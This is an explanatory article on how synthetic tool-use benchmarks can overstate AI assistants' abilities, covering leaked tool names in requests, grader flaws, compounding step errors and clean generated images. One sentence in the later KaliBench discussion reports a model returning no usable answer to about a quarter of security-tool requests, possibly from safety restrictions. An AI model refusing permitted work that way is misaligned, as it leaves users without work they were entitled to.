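# Do synthetic tool-use benchmarks overstate what AI assistants can do? GAIA, GTA and tests of real-world tool use

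## What tool-use benchmarks measure and when a score overstates ability

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI assistant can work with outside programs. The assistant is built on a large language model, which produces text and cannot search the web or run programs on its own, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or software that reads the text in an image. A benchmark supplies requests and tools, and its score is the share of tasks, or of single steps, that the assistant gets right. Companies quote these scores to compare models, and buyers use them to judge what an assistant will be able to do at work.

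Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *GTA* that many benchmarks reveal little about how a model handles real problems because they use machine-written requests, single-step tasks and dummy tools. In response, the researchers built a benchmark of human-written requests about real images. GAIA, an older attempt at realism, is a set of questions that are simple for people but take a machine many steps.

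An example from *ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025), a collection of about 23,000 questions on images, shows what a tool-use task involves. The user supplies a photo of a drinks can and asks where someone can buy the soda. The model also receives a list of tools, with a note on what each one takes in and gives back. It first writes that it needs the brand and flavour before it can look for a seller. Then it makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here an image describer) and passes it arguments (here the photo). The tool returns a short paragraph about a can of Postobon apple soda on a light blue surface, with a colourful tiled mural behind it. The model has to ignore the mural, pick out the brand, put it into the next call, most naturally a web search, and read what comes back. It then either searches again or answers. A model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the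 result and chooses the next action is called an agent.

A task's tool chain is the full, ordered record of the calls that solve it. Wang and colleagues write each step as a tool, its arguments and the value it returned. The scaffold (or harness) is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and retries, and it runs the tools when the model calls them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. A better score may therefore come from a better scaffold.

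A deployed tool runs and can return a wrong or cluttered result, whereas a simulated tool gives a scripted or model-written reply. An explicit request names the tool or spells out the steps ("describe this picture, then search the web for the brand"), while an implicit request states only the goal, as the question about the soda does.

Benchmarks differ just as much in what they score, so two scores of 70% for "tool use" may measure very different things. In step-by-step mode, as Wang and colleagues define it, the model sees the first few steps of the correct chain and predicts only the next one, and no tool runs. For the soda, such a test would give the model the description of the can and check whether it then calls the search tool with sensible arguments. In end-to-end mode, the model makes every call itself, works with whatever the tools return, and passes or fails on its final answer.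 *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) contrasts two other benchmarks: BFCL, which scores individual function calls by their structure, and τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations and checks the state of the database at the end.

### What it means to overstate

A score overstates ability when it exceeds the agent's success rate in the use that the score is taken to predict. A benchmark provides only the score, so someone has to specify the use and measure the success rate there, which rarely happens. Evidence that a score predicts success in use is called predictive validity, and *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) lists it among the kinds of evidence that a measurement needs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles discussed their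 benchmark's validity and nearly all had at least one weakness.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared benchmark results with maintainers' judgements in programming. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to repair reported faults in open-source software and passes when its repair gets through the project's tests. METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed. If that proportion held for every agent, a score of 60% would correspond to about 30% of faults repaired to the maintainers' satisfaction. METR does not conclude that the agents are incapable of better, since a human programmer would get comments and a second try, and the agents did not. The overstatement is therefore large for an agent that works unattended, but may be much smaller for one whose work is reviewed.

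A single-attempt score also overstates how reliable an agent is for a customer who needs the same result every day. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time.

A benchmark can inflate every model's score and still rank the models correctly. If easy requests add 15 points to every score, the inflated scores mislead someone deciding whether to use an assistant at all, but not someone choosing between two. The ranking goes wrong only when a flaw helps some models more than others, or when the benchmark measures a skill other than the one that decides success. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose the right tool more often than GPT-4 in step-by-step mode (70% against 61%) but gave fewer correct final answers end to end (42% against 47%). The second gap is about nine questions out of 172, which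 is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the better agent, but it is still a reason not to treat a ranking on tool choice as a ranking on finished tasks.

### Two conditions for a valid score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two conditions a benchmark must meet for its scores to reflect ability. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. It has outcome validity when the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

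A benchmark score overstates ability when an agent that lacks the ability being tested can still complete the task, or when the grader passes a wrong answer. The score can also be too low if something like a website outage stops a capable agent from completing the task, or if the grader rejects a right answer because its format was unexpected.

The usual complaints about synthetic tests fit this scheme. A hint in the request threatens task validity. If the soda question told the agent to describe the photo and then search, an agent that can't plan could pass. That is a defect only if the benchmark is supposed to measure planning. The hint does no harm in a test of whether a model can fill in the arguments of a call correctly. An artificial scene also threatens task validity. A generated picture of one can on a white background doesn't test whether an agent can find a label among clutter,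 though it may be a good test of what the agent does once it has the brand name. Faulty graders threaten outcome validity. A grader that only looks for a shop's name in the answer would pass an agent that wrote that the shop does not stock the soda.

Both kinds of fault occur in well-known benchmarks. Some τ-bench requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, so the score was inflated and the ranking was wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the fault is in the grader. Its tests miss some faulty repairs, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard are wrong as a result.

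A benchmark that meets both conditions may still not predict how well an assistant handles a particular user's inputs. If its tasks were sound and its grader flawless, but its images were all sharp photos with English labels, its score would be a poor predictor of performance on crumpled receipts in Spanish.

### How errors add up over several steps

Step-by-step scores can overstate how often an agent completes a task, even when every test item is fair. Suppose the soda task takes four steps: describe the photo, search for the brand, search for a seller, and write the answer. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. An agent with an accurate step score of 90% would therefore fail the task about one time in three.

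In general, with accuracy *p* at each step, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*:

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 82% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to find how many steps a task can have before success falls to a given rate *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p*, rounded up, where *p* is the accuracy on each step. For a success rate of one half, that is 7 steps at 90% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. A benchmark of single steps can therefore also understate progress, since a rise from 90% to 99% means that an agent can handle tasks about ten times as long.

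Real agents break the formula's assumptions in ways that can make its estimates too high or too low, so Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call it only a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

An early mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then planted errors in the record of the model's earlier turns. Models were much more accurate at turn 100 with a clean record, and their accuracy fell as more errors were planted. Step-by-step mode always supplies a clean record. Its score can therefore be too high both because it doesn't multiply accuracy across steps and because the single-step accuracy is higher than the agent would manage when building on its own earlier work. Models that reason at length before they answer were largely immune,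 so the effect probably matters less for current assistants than for those of 2023 or 2024.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found a similar dependence between steps in realistic tool use, based on repeated runs of 22 models on 108 tasks. Lee classed a call as off-path if it used a tool that most of the successful runs on that task did not use. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too. This is good evidence that steps are not independent, but weaker evidence that errors cause further errors, because an unusual call is not necessarily wrong and a legitimate detour often takes several unusual calls in a row.

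Recovering from errors has the opposite effect. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on computer and web tasks. The agents repaired 725 of these without help, typically within two or three steps. They completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired all their errors and in 20.6% of the runs where they repaired none. Part of that difference may be because errors are easier to repair on easy tasks. But even 20.6% is well above the zero that the formula predicts after an error.

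Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how much repair can matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% are clean. The probabilities were chosen for illustration, not measured.

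Success also clusters by task. If an agent gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, its accuracy per step and its rate of finished tasks are both 90%, however long the tasks are. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and one where each step succeeds or fails independently, so an end-to-end score can't be calculated from a step-by-step one. The step-by-step score can even be the lower of the two. In the GTA tests, GPT-4's accuracy on arguments was 38%, but it answered 47% of the questions correctly when it did the whole task itself. A likely reason is that step-by-step scoring compares each call with one reference chain, while an agent working freely can reach the answer by another route or try again after a failed call.

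### The three parts that can be synthetic

In a synthetic task, a template or a model produced at least one part that would otherwise come from real use: the request, the scene (the image or document that the request is about) or the tool's response. Any of these can be synthetic while the others are real. In the soda example, the photo is real and the tools run, but a model wrote the question after an automated pipeline had applied tools to the photo to see what they would return. Calling a whole benchmark "synthetic" therefore doesn't show which parts are. Each synthetic part can make a task easier in a different way: a request can reveal the plan, a generated scene can leave out clutter, and a simulated tool can leave out bad results.

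Builders accept these risks mainly because of cost. Wang and colleagues paid people to write the requests and work through every tool chain by hand, which produced 229 tasks. Yin and colleagues automated the writing and produced a hundred times as many, enough to train a model as well as test one.

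## Requests that give away which tools to use

The cheapest way to produce thousands of test requests is to start from the tools. A program picks a few tools from a catalogue and gives their names and descriptions to a language model, which writes a request that would need those tools. The builders already know the correct tools, so they don't have to pay anyone to work out each solution by hand. But because the model has the tool descriptions in its input, its request tends to repeat their wording.

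ToolBench, a benchmark and training set from 2023, is a large example of this method. Its builders collected 16,464 APIs (documented interfaces through which one program can call another) from the online catalogue RapidAPI and had ChatGPT write nearly 200,000 requests for them. *ToolPlanner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from a user planning a hiking trip. The user asks for places to stay near 39.5501° N, 105.7821° W "using the TrueWay Places API", and for the location of a Denver street address from a named geocoding service. Few hikers would know the exact coordinates of their destination or which API to use.

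Wu and colleagues at Xiaomi noticed that people online describe their situation or the kind of information they need and rarely mention a tool. They asked three people to rate 100 requests for realism from 1 to 3. Requests that only described the user's situation averaged 2.94, the original ToolBench wording averaged 2.60, and requests that listed API names averaged 2.19.

Newer pipelines still start with the tools and write requests to fit them. To build a benchmark of 900 science tasks, *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled groups of compatible tools and had GPT-5.1 choose a path through each group and write a question for it. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had o4-mini look for chains in which one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input, then write a task around each chain. Its filter drops any task that scores below 9 out of 10 for solvability,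 but requires only a 5 for usefulness to real people. This filter may favour requests that spell everything out, since those are the easiest to recognise as solvable.

### What four early benchmarks give away

To argue for GTA, Wang and colleagues compare one of its requests with requests from three older benchmarks. The ToolBench request asks for ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) of an equation, and then of a piece of text. The correct tools are two for turning text into ASCII art and one for equations, so the request describes both jobs in almost the same words a tool description would use.

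The example request from m&m's, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that often involve images, names no tools but lists the steps. A user wants an illustration for a children's book and adds that afterwards "we also need to identify all the objects, then add labels to them". The reference solution is image generation, object detection and tagging, in that order, so an agent only has to turn each step into a tool call.

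APIBench covers 1,716 machine-learning APIs from three public collections of models. In the example, a zoo wants to detect animals' movements, and the request is for one or two lines of Python that call an API from TensorFlow Hub, one of those collections. The agent still has to find a suitable model there, which may be hard, but the task takes only one call, so it couldn't test planning even if the request were worded differently.

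The evidence is weakest for API-Bank, which covers everyday functions such as booking a hotel or playing music. Wang and colleagues say that "most" of the older benchmarks rely on machine-written requests with explicit steps, but they give no example from API-Bank. Wu and colleagues list it among the datasets whose builders chose the tools before writing the instructions, which makes it likely that some requests give away the tools but doesn't show how many do.

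GTA's own example asks the agent to turn a table into a chart of the type shown in a sample picture. The task requires image description, text recognition and plotting, but the request doesn't mention the first two, in keeping with GTA's rule against obvious references to a tool. The contrast is clear, but it rests on one request per benchmark, chosen by the builders of a competing benchmark. These examples illustrate the kinds of leak but don't measure how much they raise scores.

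### Matching words instead of planning

An agent given the explicit version of the soda request ("describe this picture, then search the web for the brand") could match each phrase to the tool with a similar description and call the tools in the order given. It would not have to work out what information it needs to find a seller.

The same shortcut can help a retriever, a search program that developers add when a catalogue is too large to show the model in full. The retriever picks the tools that look most relevant to the request and passes only those to the model. The simplest retrievers, such as BM25 and TF-IDF, score each tool by the words its description shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. They can't work out what a task requires, so any success they have comes from shared vocabulary.

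*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested the effect of hiding words in the tool list while leaving the task unchanged. With special tools for repairing Android apps that fail to compile, the agent succeeded on 74.0% of first attempts. Its success rate was 73.5% when the tools' names were replaced with labels such as "tool_A", but fell to 63.4% when keywords in their descriptions were masked. Descriptions therefore mattered much more than names, at least with this small set of tools. Some of that drop is to be expected, because an agent needs a description to know what a tool does. Even with both names and descriptions masked, the agent succeeded more often than one that had only a general command line (64.9% against 54.3%).

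### The same requests with the tool vocabulary removed

In April 2026, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues published VGToolBench, a reworded copy of ToolBench, in *Tool Retrieval Bridge*. They gave GPT-4o each request together with its correct tools and told it to remove references to specific APIs, replace technical terms with everyday ones and keep the user's core requirements. Each rewritten request keeps the original's list of correct tools, so if a retriever scores lower on the copy, the rewriting must be the cause.

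Chen and colleagues measured retrieval with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when the retriever places correct tools nearer the top of its list. In its simplest form, a correct tool at rank *i* scores 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.43 at rank 4. NDCG is the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible sum. If a request has two correct tools and the retriever puts them at ranks 1 and 4, NDCG is 1.43 / 1.63, or 0.88. NDCG@5 counts only the first five ranks and NDCG@10 the first ten. The table gives the average of the two, multiplied by 100, for the original and then the rewritten requests.

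| Retriever | I1: one tool | I2: several tools, same category | I3: several tools, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 23.6 → 13.0 | 18.7 → 9.3 | 26.2 → 14.8 |
| TF-IDF (shared words) | 47.8 → 32.9 | 39.3 → 24.6 | 40.6 → 20.0 |
| AdaEmbedding (general-purpose, by meaning) | 57.1 → 47.6 | 37.6 → 29.5 | 49.1 → 43.1 |
| ToolRetriever (by meaning, trained on ToolBench) | 85.5 → 67.8 | 77.8 → 54.0 | 66.5 → 52.4 |

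Every retriever did worse on every subset. Chen and colleagues lead with BM25's relative fall of 50.39% on I2, although TF-IDF fell slightly further on I3 (50.87%). ToolRetriever's largest relative fall was 30.72%, on I2.

Measured in points rather than percentages, ToolRetriever had the largest fall in the table, losing 24 points on I2. The word-counting program BM25 fell by 50% on the same subset, but that was only nine points because its score was low to begin with. ToolRetriever's lead over the general-purpose AdaEmbedding on I2 shrank from 40 points to about 25, which suggests that some of the lead came from familiarity with ToolBench's phrasing. *ToolSense* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that store knowledge of tools in their own parameters. After training only on ToolBench-style requests, these models retrieved tools badly for short requests such as "Create a branded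 short link for our product page".

#### One request before and after

The instructions to GPT-4o include two worked examples. In one, a user is organising a gaming tournament for a company and asks for "the statistics and ratings of highly skilled players" in games "like Dota 2 and World of Tanks", and for advice on accessories. The correct tools are a World of Tanks statistics service, two functions of a Dota 2 service and two functions of a site that lists game deals. In the rewritten request, the user asks for "player stats for top players in popular games" and "some good gaming gear".

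The rewrite does sound more like a person typing into a chat window. It has also lost the names of the games, which aren't tool jargon. They are what the user wants to know about. Without them, statistics for any popular game would answer the request, but the scoring still accepts only the World of Tanks and Dota 2 tools. A retriever that returned a good service for another game would get no credit. (The game-deals site is an odd choice for someone who wants accessories even in the original, so not all the errors come from the rewriting.)

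The second worked example changes the wording but keeps the substance. A user who wants music for a family playlist first asks for "popular tracks from different genres" and, after the rewrite, for "hit songs from different music styles". A retriever that fails on the second version has failed because of vocabulary. The headline drop mixes changes in vocabulary with losses of information, in unknown proportions. Since GPT-4o was shown the tournament example as a model to follow, the loss of information is unlikely to be rare.

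Missing information can lower scores far more than missing vocabulary. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from tasks in MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, and sorted the results into classes by how much the removal mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 14% after removals classed as outcome-critical and 90% after those classed as benign. GPT-5.2 also solved all the original tasks, then 14% after outcome-critical removals and 95% after benign ones. Better planning can't recover a date or a name that the user never gave, so a low score on such requests doesn't show that the original score was inflated. The right response is often to ask, and when Opus 4.5 could ask a user, it solved 70% of the outcome-critical tasks.

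The rewrites are also one model's imitation of vague users, written by GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce biases and miss real ambiguity. For instance, each rewritten request is still one complete message, whereas real users may spread a request over a conversation, as in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026).

#### From finding tools to using them

A 50% fall in NDCG, a measure of retrieval quality, doesn't mean that agents finish half as many tasks. Retrieval quality matters only to an agent that relies on a retriever, and GTA has just 14 tools, so a model can read all their descriptions at once. Even with a large catalogue, an agent may search again after a poor first result or solve the task with a tool that isn't on the reference list.

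As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained a small "bridge" model to turn vague requests back into detailed ones before they reach the retriever. On I2 it raised ToolRetriever's score from 54.0 to 65.2, recovering nearly half of the loss. Their one result on tool use after retrieval comes from testing the bridge on BFCL-live, a human-curated part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B making the calls. The share of correct calls, averaged with equal weight across four categories of request, rose from 49.1% to 54.8%, and more than half of the gain came from one category.

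The result shows that more specific wording can help a small model make correct calls. But Chen and colleagues did not compare how many tasks the same agents finished with the original and the rewritten requests, so the result doesn't show how much ToolBench's wording inflates task success.

### Same task, different hint

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that experiment. It selected working APIs in ten areas, such as travel and finance, had a language model compose sets of calls, and paired each set with two requests. The explicit request specifies what the tools must do and with which settings. The indirect request is supposed to convey the same constraints through everyday cues, so "sort hotels by review score" becomes "hotels with good record". A second model compared each final answer with the reference answer.

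| Model | Explicit request | Indirect request | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 49.8% | 41.3 |
| Claude 4 | 90.5% | 51.7% | 38.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2% | 44.8% | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8% | 47.9% | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.9% | 45.8% | 43.1 |
| o4-mini | 86.3% | 47.2% | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.4% | 38.0% | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% | 26.3% | 51.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.6% | 38.7% | 33.9 |
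| Claude 3.7 | 71.4% | 24.6% | 46.8 |

The average fall is 43 points. Models mostly had trouble choosing tools. Claude 4 picked exactly the right set for 85% of explicit requests and 45% of indirect ones, while its score for filling in arguments fell only from 84% to 79%. Among the failures, He and colleagues found models that misread the user's intent and chose irrelevant tools. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) gives examples of a related failure, in which models didn't use helpful tools because the instructions didn't explain how and when to use them.

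Claude 4 still scored far lower on indirect requests than on explicit ones (42% versus 93%) when it worked in a loop, reading each result before making its next call.

He and colleagues also measured how retrieval affects task success, which VGToolBench does not. When a retriever picked 20 tools from the right subject area, it found 91% of the reference tools for explicit requests and 58% for indirect ones. Claude 4's accuracy on indirect requests fell from 52% when it had every tool in the area to 26% when it was given only the retriever's choices. Its accuracy on explicit requests barely changed. Poor retrieval can therefore halve task success, but Claude 4 failed about half of the indirect requests even with every tool in the area.

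This is better evidence than VGToolBench offers, because it counts correct answers and because He and colleagues removed duplicate tools, leaving fewer legitimate alternatives for the grader to reject. But it shares some of VGToolBench's weaknesses. A model wrote both versions of each request, and "good record" could reasonably mean few complaints instead of high review scores, so an agent may lose marks for a sensible reading. People checked the requests to reduce such ambiguity, but some of the 43 points probably still reflects lost information. The paired requests also cover only tasks whose calls are independent of one another, so they test whether a model can infer which tools it needs but provide little evidence of whether it can work out their order.

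A benchmark of explicit requests also overstates ability more when users write indirectly more often. If half of users' requests were like the indirect ones here, Claude 4 would get about 71% of all requests right, so its score of 90.5% on explicit requests would be 19 points too high. If the requests came from a program that specifies each job precisely, the explicit score could be about right.

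#### Names and documentation

*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn 5,000 plain-language requests into exact commands for security software. It used the same requests in three conditions to separate the effect of seeing tool names from the effect of seeing documentation. In the first condition, the model saw only the request. In the second, it also saw the names of 20 candidate tools, including the right one, and in the third it saw their documentation as well. A command counted as correct only if the tool and every argument matched the reference.

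| Model | Request only | With 20 tool names | With names and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 18.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 20.9% | 27.7% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.3% | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| Mean of 24 model configurations | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |

The list of names raised correct tool choice from 72% to 95% on average, but raised the share of exact commands by only six points. Documentation raised that share by another 45 points. A hint about which tool to use thus helps little when the hard part is getting the arguments right. The hint helped much more in TRAJECT-Bench, where choosing tools was the hard part and models had the tool descriptions with or without the hint.

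Giving models documentation can also change their ranking. Without hints, GLM-5.2 was twice as accurate as the much smaller Qwen3 8B, but with documentation it was less accurate. A buyer who chose between them using the scores with documentation would pick the worse model for work that requires already knowing the tools.

Casual language alone had almost no effect. When Li and colleagues reworded the requests informally for eight model configurations, a broader score that gives partial credit fell by less than one point in every condition. Messy wording, with grammatical errors and missing words, lowered scores by 3.2 points when models had no other help. This makes it less likely that the falls in TRAJECT-Bench come just from a casual tone. But KaliBench's requests are machine-written from documentation, so some tool vocabulary may have leaked into all three conditions. The test also scores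 a single command without running it, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would recover from a mistake.

#### Comparisons that change more than the hint

One older experiment seems to show that hints in a request make models less likely to complete the task. Wu and colleagues made MGToolBench by writing ToolBench requests at five levels of detail, from a bare description of the user's situation to the original wording. On 100 test tasks, GPT-4 passed 71% at the vaguest level and 41% with the original wording. ChatGPT, a weaker model, passed 42% and 20%.

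But users ask for less in the vaguest requests. In the original version of one request, the user asks for hotels near a set of coordinates in Barcelona, details of each hotel and live traffic information, while in the short version they ask for a hotel near the city centre. A run also passed if it ended in any meaningful answer, which is easier to give when the user has asked for less. At the three levels in between, the requests kept the same description of the user's situation and added categories, tools or API names. GPT-4 passed 60%, 68% and 62% of these. With 100 tasks per level, differences of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that hints help or hurt.

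The science benchmark by Tang and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its easiest questions specify the tools directly and its hardest give only a research goal, but the easiest also take only one or two tools, while the hardest take five to ten. GPT-5.4 mini, working in a loop of reasoning and tool calls, answered 71% of the easiest questions and 20% of the hardest. If the success rate fell by the same proportion with each tool used, as in the formula in the previous section, 71% on tasks averaging 1.5 tools would become about 18% on tasks averaging 7.5, so the number of tools alone could account for the whole fall.

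MCP-Bench gives models 250 tools from 28 live services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. After generating each task, Wang, Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite it as a "fuzzy" request without tool names or steps. If a task needed precise inputs, the rewrite had to keep every number, which guards against the loss of information seen in VGToolBench. Testing agents on both versions would have shown how much the tool names and steps help, but the agents received only the fuzzy one. GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 20 models, 0.749 out of 1, and the main results don't show how much higher it would have been with the steps spelled out.

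Even the fuzzy requests give away which tools to use. In one, a user planning a camping trip from Denver asks for active alerts, visitor centre hours, a campsite or an event, driving directions and the change in elevation. The task's tools include getAlerts, getVisitorCenters, getCampgrounds, getEvents, maps_directions and maps_elevation. Rewriting a list of calls as friendly prose without tool names does not make the request implicit if the user still asks for one thing per tool.

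### Whether stronger models lose less

Within each of two model families in TRAJECT-Bench, the stronger model lost less from indirect wording. Claude 4 lost 39 points and Claude 3.7 lost 47, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 41 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 52. The pattern nearly disappears across all ten models, where the five that scored best on explicit requests lost 42 points on average and the other five lost 43. The top five did keep a larger share of their explicit score (53% against 44%). Indirect wording was a serious obstacle for every model tested, but those models date from 2025.

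In KaliBench, Li and colleagues tested the leading commercial models of 2026 only without hints, so the results show only the most that hints could have helped them. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the exact command for 61.7% of the requests on its own. Tool names and documentation could therefore add at most 38 points to its score, compared with the average of 51 they added across the 24 open-weight configurations. Claude Opus 5 was right on 59.9% of the requests it answered, but it returned no usable answer to about a quarter of all requests, possibly because of safety restrictions. Both models evidently need less help than most of the open ones. This must be partly because they have learned how widely used security tools work. That knowledge would not help them with a company's private tools, which a model can know only from the descriptions it receives.

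## Generated images and simulated tools

Even when a request states only a goal, a benchmark can make the agent's task easier than it would be in real use. The image may contain nothing misleading, and the tools may never return a result the agent should doubt.

Benchmark builders who need a picture of a restaurant bill for a question about its total can have a program draw it from a template or describe it to an image generator. Either way they start from the question, so the picture tends to contain little beyond what the question needs: a few lines of sharp type, one total and a plain background. A diner's photo of a real bill may have a crease through the prices, a second bill underneath, and separate amounts before tax, after tax and with a suggested tip. The agent then has to work out which number is the right one, instead of just reading the number at the bottom as it could on the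 synthetic bill.

Counting gets easier in the same way. Six mugs drawn side by side are easier to count than six on a crowded shelf, where some are half hidden and a sugar bowl looks much like a mug.

In a tool-use task, misreading an image also spoils the steps that follow, so a clean image helps with those steps too. If the agent in the soda example misreads the brand, the search engine may return accurate results about the wrong drink, with no sign of the mistake.

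Artificial images can also be hard to read, though. Image generators can garble small lettering, and a program can draw a chart with thirty overlapping lines. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether generated images raise scores.

### The same question on clean and photographed images

The best test would keep the question and the content fixed and change only the image. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) does this for diagrams, although it degrades the images artificially instead of photographing them. Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 170 diagrams from clean and degraded images, and got 167 exactly right from the clean ones. Making the images look like photographs had no measurable effect. Three diagrams were transcribed correctly only from the clean version and two only from the photo-like one. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 30, which discards fine detail, reduced the number correct to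 153, a fall of 8.2 percentage points. Heavier compression, at quality 10, lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points, which could be chance. These results give little support to the idea that a photographic look is itself a serious obstacle, at least for this model and when the image contains only the diagram.

Real photographs cause more trouble. WildDoc is a set of questions about documents, charts and tables, each photographed under four conditions, with problems such as shadows, blur and warped paper. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on it. On the questions about tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 59.1% of the time, but it was right on all four photos for only 21.6% of the questions. It must therefore have answered at least half of the questions correctly from some photos and wrongly from others, because each such question can have at most three correct answers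 out of four. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, the same calculation gives at least 14%. Some of this may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same image, but the photo evidently matters even when the question and the table stay the same.

Huang and colleagues did not test the clean originals, so any estimate of the total loss from photographing a page must draw on other work. *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 92.8 on DocVQA and 85.7 on ChartQA, the established benchmarks behind two parts of WildDoc. Huang and colleagues report 63.2 and 31.9 on the photographed versions. These drops of about 30 and 54 points are too large to ignore, but the scores come from different research groups, which may have used different prompts, model versions and questions. DocVQA's clean images are also scans of real paperwork, so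 this comparison concerns the effect of photographing a page, not of generating one.

Clean images can also hide differences between models. In *CC-OCR V2* (2026), six leading models performed about equally well on clear images with ordinary lighting and horizontal text, but the gaps between them grew when the images were blurred or the layout was irregular. A ranking on clean pages could therefore be of little use to someone choosing an assistant to process phone photos.

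One result suggests, however, that a generated page can be harder for models than a real one if it looks unlike anything in their training data. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' answers when they received a text as plain characters and as an image. When a program had rendered exam questions as pictures, most models did worse than with plain text, by 1 to 8 points on two of the question sets and by more than 60 points for several models on a set of arithmetic problems. With real PDF pages of research papers, almost all models did better from the image than from the text. The study's explanation is that real pages resemble the documents the models saw in training.

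The effect of a bad photo may also depend on whether the agent reads the image directly or through a tool. *RJUA-MedDQA* (2024) tested both approaches on electronic and photographed medical documents. Distortion sharply lowered the scores of systems that ran text-recognition software and passed the result to a language model, but not those of models that took in the image directly. If that still holds, an agent that sends every image to a text-recognition tool would lose more from messy photos than one that reads them itself.

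None of these experiments gave an agent the same tool-use task once with a generated image and once with a photograph. The claim that generated images inflate tool-use scores therefore rests on comparisons between whole benchmarks, which also differ in their requests, tools, number of steps and grading.

### How often current models misread images

Current models often misread images, so clean pictures could raise their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

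That 73% is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate. It also depends on how many prompts have images and on how the prompts were chosen, since Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one recent model had failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a lower share, attributing 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture only implies. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that 61.8% of its counting questions and 37.2% of its questions about text in images got no correct answer from any model tested, including GPT-6 Astra.

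Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools, which might have helped because an agent can use them to enlarge part of a picture before it answers. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) provided such tools in *MM-ToolSandBox* and still found that misread images were the main problem. Their 258 tasks use 1,284 images from eight existing datasets. For instance, an agent might have to read prices from several product photos and put the right quantities in a shopping basket. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 48.8% of the tasks. In 53% of its failures, it carried out the right steps with wrong information from an image. It misidentified an object in 29 of these 70 cases and misread fine text in 16.

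Weaker models failed for other reasons. In about half of its failures, the smallest model tested, Qwen 3.5-4B, could not plan or carry out the main steps. Clean images might therefore raise a strong agent's score considerably but do little for a weak agent, whose planning errors would still keep its score low.

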